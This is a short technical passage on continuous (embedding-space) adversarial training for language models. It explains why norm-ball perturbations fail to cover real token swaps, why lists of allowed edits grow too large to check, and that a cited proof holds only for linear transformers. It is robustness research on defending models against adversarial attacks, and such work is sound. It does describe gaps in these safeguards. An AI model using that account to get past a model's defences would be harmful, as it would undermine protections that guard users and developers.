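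Embedding-space training restricts perturbations to a norm ball, but PGD can miss the worst point in the ball, and most changes to the text fall outside it. Xhonneux and colleagues set ε to between 5% and 10% of the average embedding length. If two tokens have embeddings of average length at right angles to each other, swapping one for the other moves the embedding by 1.41 times that length, which is at least 14 times ε.

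A guarantee could instead cover a list of allowed edits, but the list soon becomes too long to check. If each of 50 words has ten substitutes, there are 500 ways to change one word and about 2 × 10¹¹ ways to change five, and neither list includes full paraphrases. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) does prove a robustness bound that improves with the size of the embedding shifts used in training. The proof is for linear transformers, which are simplified models without the softmax attention that most language models use.
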